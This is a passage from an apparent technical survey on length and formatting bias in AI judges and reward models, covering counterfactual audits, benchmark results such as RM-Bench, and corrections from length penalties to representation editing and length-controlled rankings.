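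The choice of labels also affects how judges compare. Norman and colleagues tested the same 21 judges on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on whether an answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3-70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Agreement with human votes on chatbot answers may therefore hide large differences in judges' ability to recognize a correct answer.

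### Step 3: change only the feature

A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of a response that differ in only one feature. Soumik created such pairs by padding answers, and Zhang and colleagues did so by removing bold type. If the judge prefers one version, the feature caused the preference, provided the edit changed nothing else.

Testing specialists would call a null result discriminant evidence, which shows that scores are unrelated to something they are not supposed to measure. These specialists must usually rely on correlations between tests, because nobody can change a student's handwriting speed without changing the student's other abilities. Auditors of language models have much better evidence because they can edit the text.

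Evaluators should show each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first position doesn't distort the result, and should use enough pairs to distinguish a length bias from chance. The measure is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. If a judge has no length bias and never declares a tie, this difference varies around zero with a standard error of 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. Chance can produce a difference of 0.28 in either direction with 50 pairs, but only about 0.10 with 400.

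Auditors should also confirm that their edits left quality unchanged, which is often the hardest part. A null result applies only to the kind of edit they tried.

Auditors must also know which features to test, but reward models can learn cues that nobody would think of, such as the style of a popular model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short rule that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains the word "never". A statistical test keeps the rules that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then edits the patterns that pass out of some examples while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction shifts.

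The method was tested on classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. It confirmed that BERT used nine of ten cues, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, used only six. A model therefore does not always use the cues found in the labels. On RewardBench 2, only the search for cues in the labels was run, so the method has not yet shown which cues a reward model relies on.

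### Step 4: change only the construct

A judge that never changes its verdict would pass step 3, so Chen and colleagues measure two quantities. J(x) is the judge's verdict on a text x, and T(x) is the text after an edit T.

- Invariance, S, is the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x) when T leaves the construct unchanged.
- Sensitivity, R, is the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x) when T changes the construct.

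A judge that gives every text the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that reverses its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The average of S and R is 0.5 for both, although neither judge measures the construct, so auditors need to report S and R separately. A high R is what testing specialists call convergent evidence, meaning that scores change with the construct they are supposed to measure.

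The study's construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One language model made small edits to sentences, and a model from a different family checked them. Seven types of edit were meant to make the claim too strong and five to change only its surface features. Three human annotators, who didn't know which sentence was the original, decided whether either sentence in a pair claimed more than the evidence supported. Human judgment was essential because if a language model had decided which edits mattered, the study could only have shown whether judges agreed with that model. The researchers excluded any type of edit on which pairs of annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. From 478 sentence pairs, they kept 246 in which the edit changed the construct and 96 in which it did not.

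Seven judges in four domains then graded the sentences, and the researchers used a threshold to convert the grades into verdicts. A low threshold makes a judge more sensitive but less invariant, so they chose thresholds that gave every judge an S of at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, meaning that verdicts stayed the same after nearly all the surface edits, but also after about two-thirds of the edits that made a claim too strong.

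| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier ("some" to "all") | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighboring field | 44.5% |
| Dropping the conditions of the finding | 37.9% |
| Restating a single observation as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier ("substantially") | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge ("may reduce" to "reduces") | 21.0% |
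| Changing only register, format or word order | 5.5% |

The low figure for hedges is a concern when a judge is used to train a policy. If the judge seldom detects the removal of a justified "may", training on its scores does little to preserve such hedges.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge, with an R of 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout was the least sensitive, at 0.093. Haiku was also the least repeatable, giving the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. But random changes cannot explain most of its sensitivity, because they would also have changed its verdicts after surface edits, and only 8% of those verdicts changed.

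All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the results are weak evidence about leading ones. R also depends on the threshold and on how finely a judge grades, since a change may affect a judge's assessment too little to alter its verdict.

The biggest limitation for this topic is that S does not cover length. Two of the five surface edits made sentences longer, and the researchers excluded both because the annotators disagreed about whether they changed the claim. Agreement was 69% for padding and 40% for elaboration. Part of the problem was that the model padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which assert something new. A filter removed these phrases, but the disagreement remained. One annotator thought explaining a term more precisely, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never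 thought so.

The study reports that longer sentences received slightly better grades, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.11. Like any result from step 1, these correlations cannot show whether length was the reason for the better grades. The high S therefore neither supports the audit that found almost no verbosity bias nor contradicts the experiments that found a large one.

### RM-Bench: style against correctness

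*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies both style and correctness. Its 1,327 prompts cover chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a good response and a flawed one, and each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each version of the good response with each version of the flawed one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups.

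- In the easy comparisons, the good response has the more elaborate style.
- In the normal comparisons, both responses have the same style.
- In the hard comparisons, the flawed response has the more elaborate style.

A judge that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. Each style appears equally often among good and flawed responses in RM-Bench, which also helps explain why Chen and colleagues' baselines did so poorly on it.

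In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly in place of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong sentence, which added a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, received 4.66. The extra words raised the score by 0.19, compared with 0.01 for using the correct term.

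When the benchmark appeared, a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward, was right on 46.6% of the hard comparisons, worse than guessing. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for several older models and for the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (older) | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 46.8 |
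| Nemotron-340B-Reward (older) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward (older) | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 16.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |

The difference in the last column, which the benchmark does not report, is a better guide to reliance on style than the hard score. The newer 8-billion-parameter model scores higher than InternLM2 on hard comparisons, but it also loses more accuracy when style favors the worse response. Its higher hard score comes from judging content more accurately. The difference is also an imperfect measure, because it must shrink as a model's accuracy approaches 100% on all comparisons.

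Scores have since risen further. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model with only 8 billion parameters. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on 500 of the prompts. GPT-6 Astra was right on 90.1% of the hard comparisons, and JEV, a much cheaper commercial judge that returns only probabilities, was right on 76.6%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether JEV's confidence could flag its mistakes for a stronger judge to review. When the two responses had the same style, a randomly chosen mistake had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict 84% of the time. This fell to 76% when the flawed response was more elaborate, so style can both mislead a judge and make its mistakes harder to catch.

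RM-Bench doesn't isolate style completely, because its concise responses are summaries. In the chat section, the good responses average 40 tokens in their concise form and 351 in their detailed form, so the summaries must leave out much of the content. A judge of correctness should still reject a detailed but wrong answer. But for open-ended advice, where coverage is part of the construct, the difference between easy and hard scores would overstate the bias.

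### Severity and halo

Human raters and AI judges can both distort scores in ways unrelated to any one surface feature. Severity is a tendency to give low scores to all responses. Halo is a tendency to let one general impression affect several separate marks.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited 12 AI judges on 977 Brazilian practice essays in Portuguese and 1,400 American school essays, with most hypotheses and decision rules fixed in advance. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3-70B averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it. Their correlations with the human scores were still almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. The correlations for all 12 judges were between 0.47 and 0.56.

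The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they are a rough standard for how severe a judge should be. The 219-point spread between judges does not depend on these scores. On the American essays, two trained raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' average severity spanned 15–33% of it.

A judge's severity doesn't affect its choice between two responses, because it shifts both scores by the same amount, but it matters a great deal when scores are compared with a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. A model update can also shift scores. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points, which a school could easily mistake for a decline in its students' writing. Re-scoring the same 20 essays with the old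 and new versions reliably detected four of the five version changes in the study.

Halo matters to an audit of surface features because developers often ask a judge for separate marks on criteria such as accuracy and clarity. If length improves the judge's general impression, it may raise every mark, including the one for accuracy. To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a model that accounts for essay quality, judge severity and the difficulty of each criterion, then correlated the residuals.

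The AI judges showed less halo than the human raters on this measure when both scored the same American essays on the same criteria. The median for the AI judges was 0.19 on one set, where the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on another, where the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison had suggested more halo in the AI judges, which averaged 0.26 against 0.15 for trained human raters, but the AI figure came from Brazilian essays and the human figure from American ones. Sunkavalli ran the same-essay comparison only after seeing the earlier result and regards the question as open.

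Asking for each mark in a separate call reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 among six inexpensive judges. The study did not test whether length contributed to the halo. An auditor could test this by padding a response and checking which marks rise.

### What reliability statistics say about a judge

Severity and halo are useful measures from educational testing, but some of the field's other statistics are easy to misread when the rater is a language model. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points. Zhu chose which points went into each answer, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points each answer contained and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers.

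A common measure of reliability for such checklists is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, or KR-20:

K / (K − 1) · (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²).

K is the number of points on the checklist, pⱼ is the share of answers credited with point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers credited with one point tend to be credited with others. The formula has no term for the judge. Haiku's verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.522, and the correct verdicts gave 0.523.

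The KR-20 coefficient mostly reflects how much the answers differ in quality. Zhu simulated judges with the same error rate as Haiku, 4.72%, and varied only the answers. KR-20 was 0.01 when the answers were all about equally good and 0.68 when they ranged widely. The item-response study discussed earlier takes a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, but that reliability also depends on the responses.

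Zhu found similar problems with two statistics that people might use to check pass-or-fail decisions. Both require a pass mark, here five points out of ten.

| Statistic | Haiku's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are right | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

A scorer that never makes a mistake does worse than Haiku on both the dependability index and Livingston-Lewis accuracy. The dependability index compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with how much they vary by chance, and is not meant as a percentage of correct decisions. Livingston-Lewis accuracy treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list and counts chance variation in that sample as error. Both are sensible for testing whether a student would pass again with different questions, but a developer can't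 use either to find out how often the judge is right.

Some biases can improve these statistics. Random mistakes lower KR-20. At Haiku's error rates, they would have lowered it to about 0.47, but Haiku's mistakes clustered in particular answers and questions, which kept it at 0.52. A judge that credits long answers with points they don't contain would also make clustered mistakes, so its length bias could make it look more reliable.

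Zhu advises developers to calculate any such coefficient on correct labels too, as in the table, and to report how often the judge errs in each direction. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, a leniency that the reliability statistics did not reveal.

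## Correcting scores and losses for length and format

When an audit shows that a judge rewards padding, the developer can collect better data and retrain the judge. Another option is normalization, a statistical adjustment that removes a surface feature's association with a score, a ranking or a loss. It requires no new responses or labels. But longer responses are often better, so an adjustment that removes everything associated with length can also remove some information about quality.

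### Subtracting length from a reward

The simplest normalization is a length penalty:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − α · |y|,

where |y| is the length of the response and α is the price of each character or token. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a penalty of 0.001 per character, a value from earlier work. If two responses had equal rewards and one is 1,000 characters longer, the penalty puts it one point behind. The predicted chance that people prefer it falls from 50% to 27%. A fixed penalty assumes that the reward model overpays for length at the same rate on every prompt and at every length.

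In 2025, Huang, Qiu and colleagues proposed a correction that lets the rate vary with length. It treats the reward as a sum,

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|),

where r* is the unbiased reward and b is a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus at a given length, the method fits a regression to responses of similar length, with the closest ones counting most. Subtracting the estimate leaves r*. This local regression needs scored responses but no labels. It assumes that long and short responses are equally good on average, because any real difference in quality between them would become part of b.

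Shinoda and colleagues applied both corrections to two small reward models, GRM and FsfairX, and tested them on RM-Bench. In this benchmark, style favors the correct response in easy comparisons and the flawed response in hard ones.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 41.0 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 32.7 |
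| GRM | Local regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 2.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 38.6 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 22.8 |
| FsfairX | Local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −20.4 |

The length penalty reduced reliance on style and raised average accuracy by one or two points. Local regression almost eliminated the accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons for GRM but reversed it for FsfairX. FsfairX was then right on 80.1% of the hard comparisons because it had begun to favor the plainer response, but its average accuracy did not change.

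Huang and colleagues reported an average gain of 3.1 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models, and Shinoda and colleagues found that FsfairX's score on it rose from 86.7% to 90.1%. These gains may overstate the improvement because RewardBench, as noted earlier, tends to give higher scores to models that prefer short responses.

One possible cause of overcorrection is that the regression pools responses to different prompts. Fein and colleagues warn that a correction fitted to pooled data may not work when the judge chooses among responses to a single prompt. In the earlier example with trivia answers and travel plans, a straight line fitted to all four responses rises by 0.0055 points per word, although the judge favored the shorter response to each prompt. Subtracting this line from the scores increases the shorter trivia answer's lead from 0.20 to 0.48, so the correction strengthens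 the judge's preference for shorter responses. Local regression would avoid the mistake in this example because response lengths differ greatly between the two prompts. In a large dataset, responses to many different prompts have similar lengths, so the problem can return.

### What regression adjustment assumes

Even without pooling, regression adjustment can make a score worse. Suppose quality (q) and length (L) are standardized and correlate at 0.5. A fair judge's score is q, and a biased judge's is q + 0.4L. Regression adjustment subtracts the part of each score that length predicts, leaving the residual.

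For the fair judge, the regression slope is 0.5, because quality itself rises with length. The residual is

q − 0.5L.

For the biased judge, the slope is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the residual is

(q + 0.4L) − 0.9L = q − 0.5L.

The two residuals are identical. Their variance is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75 and their covariance with quality is also 0.75, so their correlation with quality is 0.75 / √0.75, or 0.87.

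| Judge's weight on length (weight on quality = 1) | Correlation with quality before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The adjustment makes both judges worse. It would help only if the weight on length exceeded the weight on quality.

This threshold depends on how closely quality and length are related. If they correlate at ρ, the residual's correlation with quality is √(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.3 this is 0.95, and the adjustment helps when the weight on length exceeds 0.37. If ρ is above about 0.71, the adjustment never helps, however biased the judge is, because length alone is then a better measure of quality than the residual. Regression adjustment is therefore safest where length is weakly related to quality, as in the take-home papers that Perelman described, and riskiest for short timed essays.

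If a policy will train on the scores, how they reward length matters as well as how they correlate with quality. The biased judge adds 0.4 points for each standard deviation of padding. The residual falls by 0.5 points for the same number of words, so the policy would learn to write too little instead of too much. The right correction for the biased judge is to subtract 0.4L, which leaves exactly q, while the fair judge needs no correction.

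The scores and lengths alone cannot show which correction is right. The biased judge's scores correlate with length at 0.72, but a fair judge's scores would too if better responses in its data were longer to that degree. Collecting more scores would not help, since both explanations predict the same correlation.

Counterfactual pairs can distinguish the two judges. If an auditor pads responses by one standard deviation of length without changing their quality, the fair judge's scores stay the same and the biased judge's scores rise by 0.4 points on average. The developer can then subtract 0.4 points from the biased judge's scores per standard deviation of length. This works only if the padding doesn't affect quality. A single rate can also be wrong for individual prompts if the judge over-rewards length on some and not on others.

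### Separate heads and fitted curves

Some methods build the correction into the reward model. ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, has two final layers, or heads, on top of the same network. One outputs a quality reward r_Q and the other a length reward r_L. Training fits their sum to people's preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, and adds a term that it tries to make as small as possible:

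|correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length.

This term is smallest when the quality head's score is uncorrelated with length and the length head's score closely tracks length. After training, developers discard the length head and use r_Q as the reward. The length head can account for the raters' preference for long responses, so the quality head doesn't have to. But a target of zero correlation relies on the same assumption as the residual, that quality and length are unrelated in the training data.

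ODIN measures the relationship between length and reward with an ordinary correlation, which captures only straight-line trends. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, allow for a curved relationship. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its reward from the response's length alone. They then alternate between training the two, eight steps at a time. The small network keeps fitting the relationship between length and reward as it changes, while the reward model learns to match human preferences without its rewards correlating with the small network's predictions.

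The measured reward rose almost linearly with response length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore subtract a length bonus that long responses had never received.

They compared the methods on conversations with an AI assistant, using reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often each model agreed with the human choice.

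| Method | All pairs | Pairs where people chose the longer response | Pairs where people chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Zhao and colleagues interpret the fall in accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% as the loss of a shortcut. But accuracy on those pairs would also fall if the correction removed information about real quality. They acknowledge that zero correlation may be the wrong target, because people often have good reasons to want more detail.

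Their results for trained policies are more persuasive. They used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs, trained a policy on them with DPO, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the starting model. The policy trained with the fitted curve won 67.3% of its comparisons, against 61.7% for the policy trained with the uncorrected reward model. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 174 tokens instead of 254. GPT-4 has often favored longer answers, so a bias toward length is unlikely to explain the higher win rate.

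### Editing internal representations

Researchers can also correct a reward model from the inside, without retraining it. A reward model converts each response into a long list of numbers, h, from which its last layer computes the reward. Fein and colleagues took their verbose and concise solutions to the same maths problems, all of them correct, and calculated the difference between the average h of the verbose solutions and the average h of the concise ones. Scaled to a length of one, this difference is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed the part of h that lies along it:

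h_corrected = h − (p · h) p.

If the last layer is a weighted sum with weights w, this edit changes the reward by

−(w · p)(p · h).

Here p · h measures how verbose the response is in the model's representation, and w · p is the reward that the model adds per unit of verbosity. The edit is therefore a length penalty whose rate comes from the reward model itself instead of from a regression on its scores. If verbosity doesn't affect the reward, w · p is zero and the edit changes nothing. If the model penalizes verbosity, w · p is negative and the edit restores the lost reward.

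The results fit this account. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for the DeBERTa model, which had rewarded padding. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalized it, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. Average accuracy across five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, much less than the five-point loss that Fein and colleagues had set as acceptable. That margin is generous because it is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

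They used the same method on hedging, with pairs that contrasted "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". Before the edit, hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and the edit reduced this penalty. But the method failed for sycophancy. On questions that a reward model could answer correctly without help, it still favored the user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

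#### Removing formatting features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) targets Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features and then reconstructs the state from the list. Most of the features are zero for any given text. The researchers had a language model write 500 responses in Markdown and make a plain-text copy of each. They chose the ten features that rose most strongly and consistently when a response had formatting, and set them to zero before reconstructing the internal state. Most of the leading candidate features were in the network's first few layers. One of them responded to the double asterisks that mark bold type.

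Across six reward models, deleting the features for Markdown raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points and lowered it on the easy ones by 5.1. Accuracy fell by about one point when both responses had the same style. The average gap between easy and hard comparisons narrowed from about 42 points to 30, so most of the reliance on style remained, probably because many of the more elaborate responses in RM-Bench are also much longer, and deleting these features doesn't change their length.

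Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler edit. They subtracted the average difference between the internal states for Markdown and plain text from every response's state. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. They conclude that format and content are too entangled for an edit without a sparse autoencoder. Fein and colleagues' results suggest a narrower conclusion, since they also edited the internal state directly and lost little accuracy. They remove only as much of the direction as a response contains, whereas the simpler edit subtracts the same amount from every response, including plain ones that have no formatting to remove. After the simpler edit, one of the reward models favored the plainer response, scoring 20.8% on easy comparisons and 81.5% on hard ones.

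Formatting features also don't play the same role in every reward model. When Sun and colleagues deleted the ten features they had found in a Skywork model from the Tulu reward model, Tulu's accuracy on pairs with matching styles fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Those features may help Tulu score clarity, so developers should identify the features separately for each model.

#### Fixing neurons at their medians

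Shinoda and colleagues' own method, CIRM, identifies neurons whose activity correlates with any of five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. It then fixes these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values. The researchers chose them using 500 RewardBench examples, not counterfactual pairs, so a neuron that tracks quality could be selected because better responses tend to be longer.

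The edit changed accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons only slightly, raising it from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and lowering it from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids the losses on easy comparisons that other corrections cause, but such losses are unlikely when a correction hardly reduces the reliance on style.

Policies trained on labels from the edited reward models also often won more comparisons. For example, the win rate of a Llama 3 policy trained with GRM's labels rose from 47.5% to 50.1% on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Its answers averaged 2,201 characters instead of 2,193, so shorter answers cannot explain the improvement.

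### Controlling for length in a ranking of models

A benchmark that ranks models doesn't need a corrected score for each response. It needs an estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were no longer than its rival's. AlpacaEval asks this about 805 instructions, with a version of GPT-4 comparing each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

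P(model m beats baseline b) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

The first term is the difference in strength between the two models. In the second, d is the difference in length between their answers divided by its standard deviation, and φ is the effect of length. The function tanh levels off, so each further increase in d has less effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

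Suppose a model is exactly as strong as the baseline but always writes answers one standard deviation longer. If φ is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, and the model wins 65% of its comparisons. Setting the length term to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of 50%.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, compared with 41.9% to 51.6% after controlling for length.

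The ranking also moved closer to Arena's, which is based on human votes. The rank correlation between them rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for this improvement is only moderate (p = 0.07). The correlation measures agreement with voters rather than quality, and Arena's ranking did not yet correct for style, so it included whatever preference for length the voters had. The increase suggests that GPT-4 had favored length more than the voters did, but it can't show how much of the voters' preference was justified.

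#### Why this is different from the residual

The regression for AlpacaEval includes a term for each model's strength, which the residual in the earlier example lacks. Suppose a fair judge scores four answers, two from a strong model and two from a weak one.

| Model | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 250 | 3 |
| Strong | 350 | 3 |
| Weak | 150 | 2 |
| Weak | 250 | 2 |

In a regression on length alone, scores rise by 0.005 points per word. The strong model's answers are 100 words longer on average, so subtracting this trend reduces its lead from 1 point to 0.5, even though the judge had no length bias.

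A regression that also includes model identity estimates no effect of length, because each model's longer answer has the same score as its shorter one. The strong model therefore keeps its full lead. This kind of control estimates the effect of length by comparing longer and shorter answers from the same model, so it doesn't automatically treat better models' tendency to write more as a bias.

Correcting for length with a regression can still produce errors. If a model's longer answers win more often because they include a necessary explanation, the regression attributes that success to length and removes some of it from the scores of models that usually write more. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the regression can't separate the model's strength from the effect of length.

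A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting a model's weaker answers down to a few characters and leaving intact only strong ones of about the baseline's length. These answers won only 3.7% of their comparisons, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and estimated a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value. This reduced the estimate to 12.2%, still more than three times the actual win rate.

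Neither kind of ranking control corrects the judge's verdicts on individual answers, so a developer who trains a policy on those verdicts still rewards it for length.

#### Arena's style control

Arena adopted a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style features to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ).

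Each β is a model's strength, and the four z's are differences in token length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They scale each difference by its total. For length, that gives

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. All the models share the same four style coefficients, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate effect of length for each model.

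Length had by far the largest effect of the four. Once the ranking controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first on difficult prompts. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang caution that the result is observational. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the regression would treat part of the gain in accuracy as an effect of style. They planned randomized experiments to find out how much this matters.

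Arena still uses style control in 2026. It publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents both with and without the correction, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the code public, so anyone can see how much a model's position depends on style control. But the coefficients do not suit every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 Arena made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

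Arena has since used the same technique for other biases. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models partway through the conversation. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a term for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing ranking that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Correcting for position and loading time is easier to justify than correcting for length, because neither is part of what makes an answer good.

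### Changing the preference loss

DPO has no separate reward to correct, so developers have to change the loss. Raters prefer long responses, and the loss magnifies differences in length because it sums over tokens. A change that counteracts one of these effects doesn't necessarily counteract the other.

Park and colleagues' length-regularized DPO, from 2024, addresses the raters' preference. It starts from the assumption that the reward behind people's choices includes a bonus of α for every token, and trains the policy to maximize r − α|y| instead of r. The best policy is then proportional to

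π_ref(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) − α|y|) / β ).

Solving for r and putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the derivation of ordinary DPO, gives the loss

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ).

The last term is new. If α is 0.01 and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term equals 1, so before training begins the loss predicts a 73% chance that people would choose the preferred response. Because length explains part of the choice, the pair's weight in training falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred response is instead 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The policy therefore learns most from pairs in which people preferred the shorter response.

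Park and colleagues reported win rates up to 20% higher than those of ordinary DPO when they controlled for length. But users of the method have to choose a value for α, and they can't determine it from the preference data, for the same reason that they can't determine how biased a judge is from its scores. If people chose longer responses because they were more complete, the penalty discourages completeness too.

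Length-normalized DPO addresses the arithmetic. It divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens:

−log σ( (β / |y_w|) log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − (β / |y_l|) log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

In the earlier example, where training made every token 5% more likely, ordinary DPO gave the 300-token response three times the implied reward of the 100-token one. With β still at 0.1, averaging gives both responses the same implied reward, 0.1 × 0.049 = 0.0049. Because this is so small, developers use a much larger β with this loss. At β = 10, both responses would have an implied reward of 0.49.

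If raters prefer padded responses, however, length-normalized DPO still makes padded responses more likely. It only removes the extra credit they would get in the loss for having more tokens. The same is true of Lu and colleagues' method, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses.

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, also averages over tokens, but it does without the reference model. Its implied reward is

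(β / |y|) log π(y | x),

and its loss requires the preferred response to lead by a margin γ:

−log σ( (β / |y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ ).

Averaging matters even more here because there is no reference model to subtract. Log-probabilities are never positive, so their sum falls with every additional token. If the average log-probability per token is −1, a 100-token response totals −100 and a 300-token response totals −300. Whenever people preferred the longer response, training would have to make up the difference, which would push the model strongly towards long responses. With averaging, both responses start at −1. Meng, Xia and Chen reported that SimPO outperformed DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval without making responses much longer.

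However, averaging loses part of DPO's justification, because the derivation of the original loss requires the sum over tokens. It also gives each token in a 300-token response a third of the influence it would have in a 100-token response, so a single wrong step in a long proof affects training less than the same step in a short one. This could be a new problem for developers who care about correctness.

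## Changing the task, the raters and the training data

Normalization adjusts scores or labels that already exist. Testing programs do most of their work earlier, when they design the task, write the scoring guide, choose the raters and decide which responses should be reviewed again. Each step has a rough counterpart in preference learning. Developers of reward models can also write their own training examples, so they can vary length and quality separately.

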